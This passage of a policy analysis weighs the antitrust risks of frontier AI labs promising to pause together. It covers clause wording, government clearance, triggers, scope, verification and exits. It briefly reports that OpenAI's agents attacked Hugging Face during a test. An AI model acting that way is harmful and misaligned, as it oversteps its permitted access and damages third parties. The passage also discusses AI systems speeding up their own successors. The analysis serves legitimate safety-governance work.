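Lab A also has a commercial reason to hesitate over the shared-auditor clause. Suppose each of the four labs' models has a 20 per cent chance of failing its tests in a given year, independently of the others. Under its own-threshold clause, Lab A has a 20 per cent chance of having to stop. Under the shared-auditor clause, a failure by any of the four labs can stop it, so its chance rises to about 59 per cent. Alaga and Schuett see an advantage in this, because a lab that wants to avoid pauses has a reason to help its rivals pass their tests.

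### Waiting for permission

People discussing the problem online have suggested a letter that would bind the labs only if every lab signed it and either the US government approved it or Congress changed the law. The letter would combine the matching clause with the clearance clause. A suggested postscript would state that a continued race could kill everyone, that stopping alone would be worse and that stopping together would be safest. The postscript is candid, but if the labs slowed down before they had permission, a plaintiff would quote it as evidence of an agreement.

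Much depends on what counts as permission. In the online discussion, a former lawyer advised informally that a president's promise not to enforce antitrust law would not be enough, because he or his successor could change course. Apple and Google treated a similar promise cautiously in January 2025, when President Trump told officials not to enforce a law that penalised app stores for offering TikTok. They kept the app out of their American stores until February, when they had written assurances from the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General could enforce that law, whereas customers and states can also sue over a pause. Another suggestion was for the government to promise three months' notice before enforcing antitrust law, but the former lawyer doubted that a court would hold it to that.

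A clause that takes effect "when the government approves" could therefore be triggered by a favourable Justice Department letter and still leave Lab A open to private lawsuits. The condition "when a statute protects this clause from federal and state antitrust claims" is safer but much less likely to be met. If Lab A also waits for clearance in Europe, the pause becomes even less likely.

Signing the letter might itself be an agreement, although nobody would have to stop yet. Similarly, companies that plan to merge routinely sign contracts that depend on regulators' approval, and the law allows this as long as they keep competing in the meantime. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million after the FTC alleged that the buyer had taken control too early and halted new drilling by the company it was buying. That case arose under a merger statute with its own waiting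 period, but labs that signed the letter would face a similar risk if they began to delay training before clearance.

Even the plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to companies asking for an exemption. The clearance clause is hard to challenge as long as the labs keep racing, but that also means it does nothing for safety until they get permission. Koenig reported that AI companies have asked for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration's dismissive answer gives them little reason to expect one soon.

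### Waiting for an order

The legal-order clause adds almost nothing, because Lab A would have to obey the law anyway, and it can mislead readers who take it for a sacrifice. Lab A could make the clause more useful by adding promises it can keep on its own: to support a law requiring a pause, to publish a plan for shutting down its training within a week, and not to move the work abroad.

No American statute can bind every frontier lab in the world, so Lab A could read the word "every" as an excuse to ignore a law that left out Chinese labs. Writing "every frontier lab within the law's reach" would prevent that reading. The clause's verb should also describe a legal requirement, because a request from an official would not protect the labs from antitrust liability.

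### What triggers the pause and what it covers

Lab A has to settle several details whichever clause it chooses. Some choices reduce the legal risk with little loss of safety, while others reduce it by committing the lab to less.

| Detail | Wording with less legal risk | Does it weaken the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model fails a published danger test | Somewhat, because some dangers have no test |
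| Scope | Only activities that the danger affects | Yes, if it leaves out training or internal use |
| Duration | Until the safety work is done, up to a latest end date | Yes, if the end date comes first |
| Restart | Each lab resumes when its own model passes | Somewhat, because labs resume at different times |
| Verification | An outsider reports only whether all the labs have stopped | Very little |
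| New firms | Any developer may join, and nobody punishes those that refuse | Somewhat, because a newcomer may overtake |
| Leaving | Any lab may leave after public notice | Yes, more so if the notice is short |

A date is the riskiest trigger for a pause, because if four labs stop on 1 March whatever their models can do, their only defence is the general case against racing. Holland & Knight describe capability checkpoints as an alternative. For example, a model that can exploit software weaknesses at a set success rate would have to pass certain alignment checks before its developer went further. The pause then has a safety reason, and rivals know what to expect.

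It is harder to decide what Lab A should do when Lab B's model fails. A could promise to stop at once, which ties its output to B's result. Or it could write: "If we learn that another lab's model has a dangerous capability, we will test our own for it within 14 days, and stop if ours fails." A would then stop because of its own model's result, and B's failure would only prompt the test. This promise is weaker than an immediate stop because A can continue during the 14 days, and it won't stop at all if its test misses the capability. But the promise keeps much of the safety benefit and requires no commitment from B.

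A joint limit on releases is the easiest to challenge under competition law, because customers notice a delayed release first. A limit on internal use, such as a ban on using a new model to design its successor, has no immediate effect on customers, though it may delay the next model they get. A training halt falls in between, because it leaves existing products alone but may delay a whole generation of new ones.

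A lab that picks the scope with the least legal risk could leave out the activity it is most worried about. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a pause that covered only releases would not have prevented the attack. If the danger is an AI system that speeds up the development of its successors, internal use matters more than release.

*Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) offers a framework for judging when a restraint is reasonably necessary to a collaboration's benefits. If the four labs were working together on a system to contain hacking agents, a ban on running such agents outside the test environment might be necessary to that work, but a ban on training image-generating models almost certainly would not be. The labs should also leave prices out of the clause. Felstead warns that even a price floor meant to pay for safety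 research could fall under the per se rule.

### How long it lasts and how it ends

A pause of fixed length is easy to check, and it limits what customers can lose. But it may not match the time needed to make the model safe. If the labs stop for three months and the repair takes five, they resume two months too early. If it takes one, they stay idle for two months with no safety reason to give a court. Lab A could instead promise to stop until its model passes a stated test, and set a date by which the pause ends unless an outside reviewer finds that the danger remains.

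The labs would also have to decide who may restart. Alaga and Schuett note that the other developers will probably want to resume before the one whose model failed. They mention a vote among the participants but warn that it may raise antitrust concerns, since rivals would be deciding together when each could resume. Letting each lab resume when its own model passes a published test carries less antitrust risk. A lab that fixes its model quickly then gets to market sooner, which preserves some competition.

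A promise that lasts only while rivals stay stopped can end too early if labs restart separately. If Lab B passes the test and resumes while Lab A's model still fails, the follower clause releases Lab A too. Lab A could add: "A rival's restart does not release us while our own model is above our danger threshold." This restores the threshold pause for the most dangerous models without adding antitrust risk.

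### Checking without sharing plans

The checks that labs need in order to trust each other to pause conflict with competition law. Companies can most safely share old figures that combine several firms' data, but a lab needs to know what each rival is doing now to catch one that cheats.

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, proposed in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the agencies presume an information exchange lawful if the information is not strategic, is old enough and is properly aggregated. As a first step, it asked them to restore a safety zone from their 1996 health-care guidance, which they withdrew in 2023. That zone required a third party to manage the exchange, data more than three months old and at least five participants. An exchange among only four labs would not qualify, and the three-month delay could give a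 lab that broke its promise to pause enough time to build a lead.

The labs could ask for much less information than a full inspection produces. Each lab's condition is that all the others have stopped, so each week the verifier needs to publish only "all four have stopped" or "not all four have stopped". If Lab A has stopped and sees the second message, it knows that it may resume, but not which rival is training. The verifier can keep release dates, model sizes and research methods to itself. The labs would still have an agreement, but a plaintiff could not claim that they used verification to swap business plans. However, one false alarm could end the whole pause, so the verifier would need a few days to check a suspicious reading before publishing.

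The verifier still needs deep access. Felstead's March article in Lawfare warned that collaboration involving unreleased models may face greater antitrust uncertainty. Labs can reduce that uncertainty by giving access to an outsider, such as an embedded evaluator, instead of to one another. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting secrets by letting auditors inspect model weights in a room with no outside network connection.

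Shared investors could leak the confidential information that the verifier protects. aicentral reports that Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Both investors also develop their own AI models. A careful clause would withhold the verifier's detailed findings from any shareholder that competes with one of the labs.

### Newcomers and exits

A clause that names B, C and D does not cover Lab E, which may reach the frontier while the others are paused. Lab A could add a competitor exception, which carries little legal risk but would let one newcomer end the pause. The labs could instead invite E to join on the same terms.

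The four labs should not try to force Lab E to pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could restrict access to computing power during a pause. A lab can ask its supplier to cut off the lab's own large training runs, but if the four labs together press suppliers to cut off Lab E, they risk a claim of an illegal boycott. Such pressure would also support critics such as David Sacks, who, according to Clubic, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

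A lab's freedom to abandon a conditional pause gives it only limited legal protection. The lab can argue that a policy it may withdraw at any time is not a commitment, which helps it show that it acts alone. But members of ordinary cartels can usually leave too, and courts still find that they agreed. A contractual penalty for leaving would make an agreement easier to prove.

A notice period makes the promise firmer without adding a penalty. Lab A could announce publicly, 30 days in advance, that it will resume training, giving its safety reasons but no release date. Its rivals would learn something about its plans, but so would its customers and regulators. Without a notice period, the other labs can rely on A's promise only until the verifier's next report.
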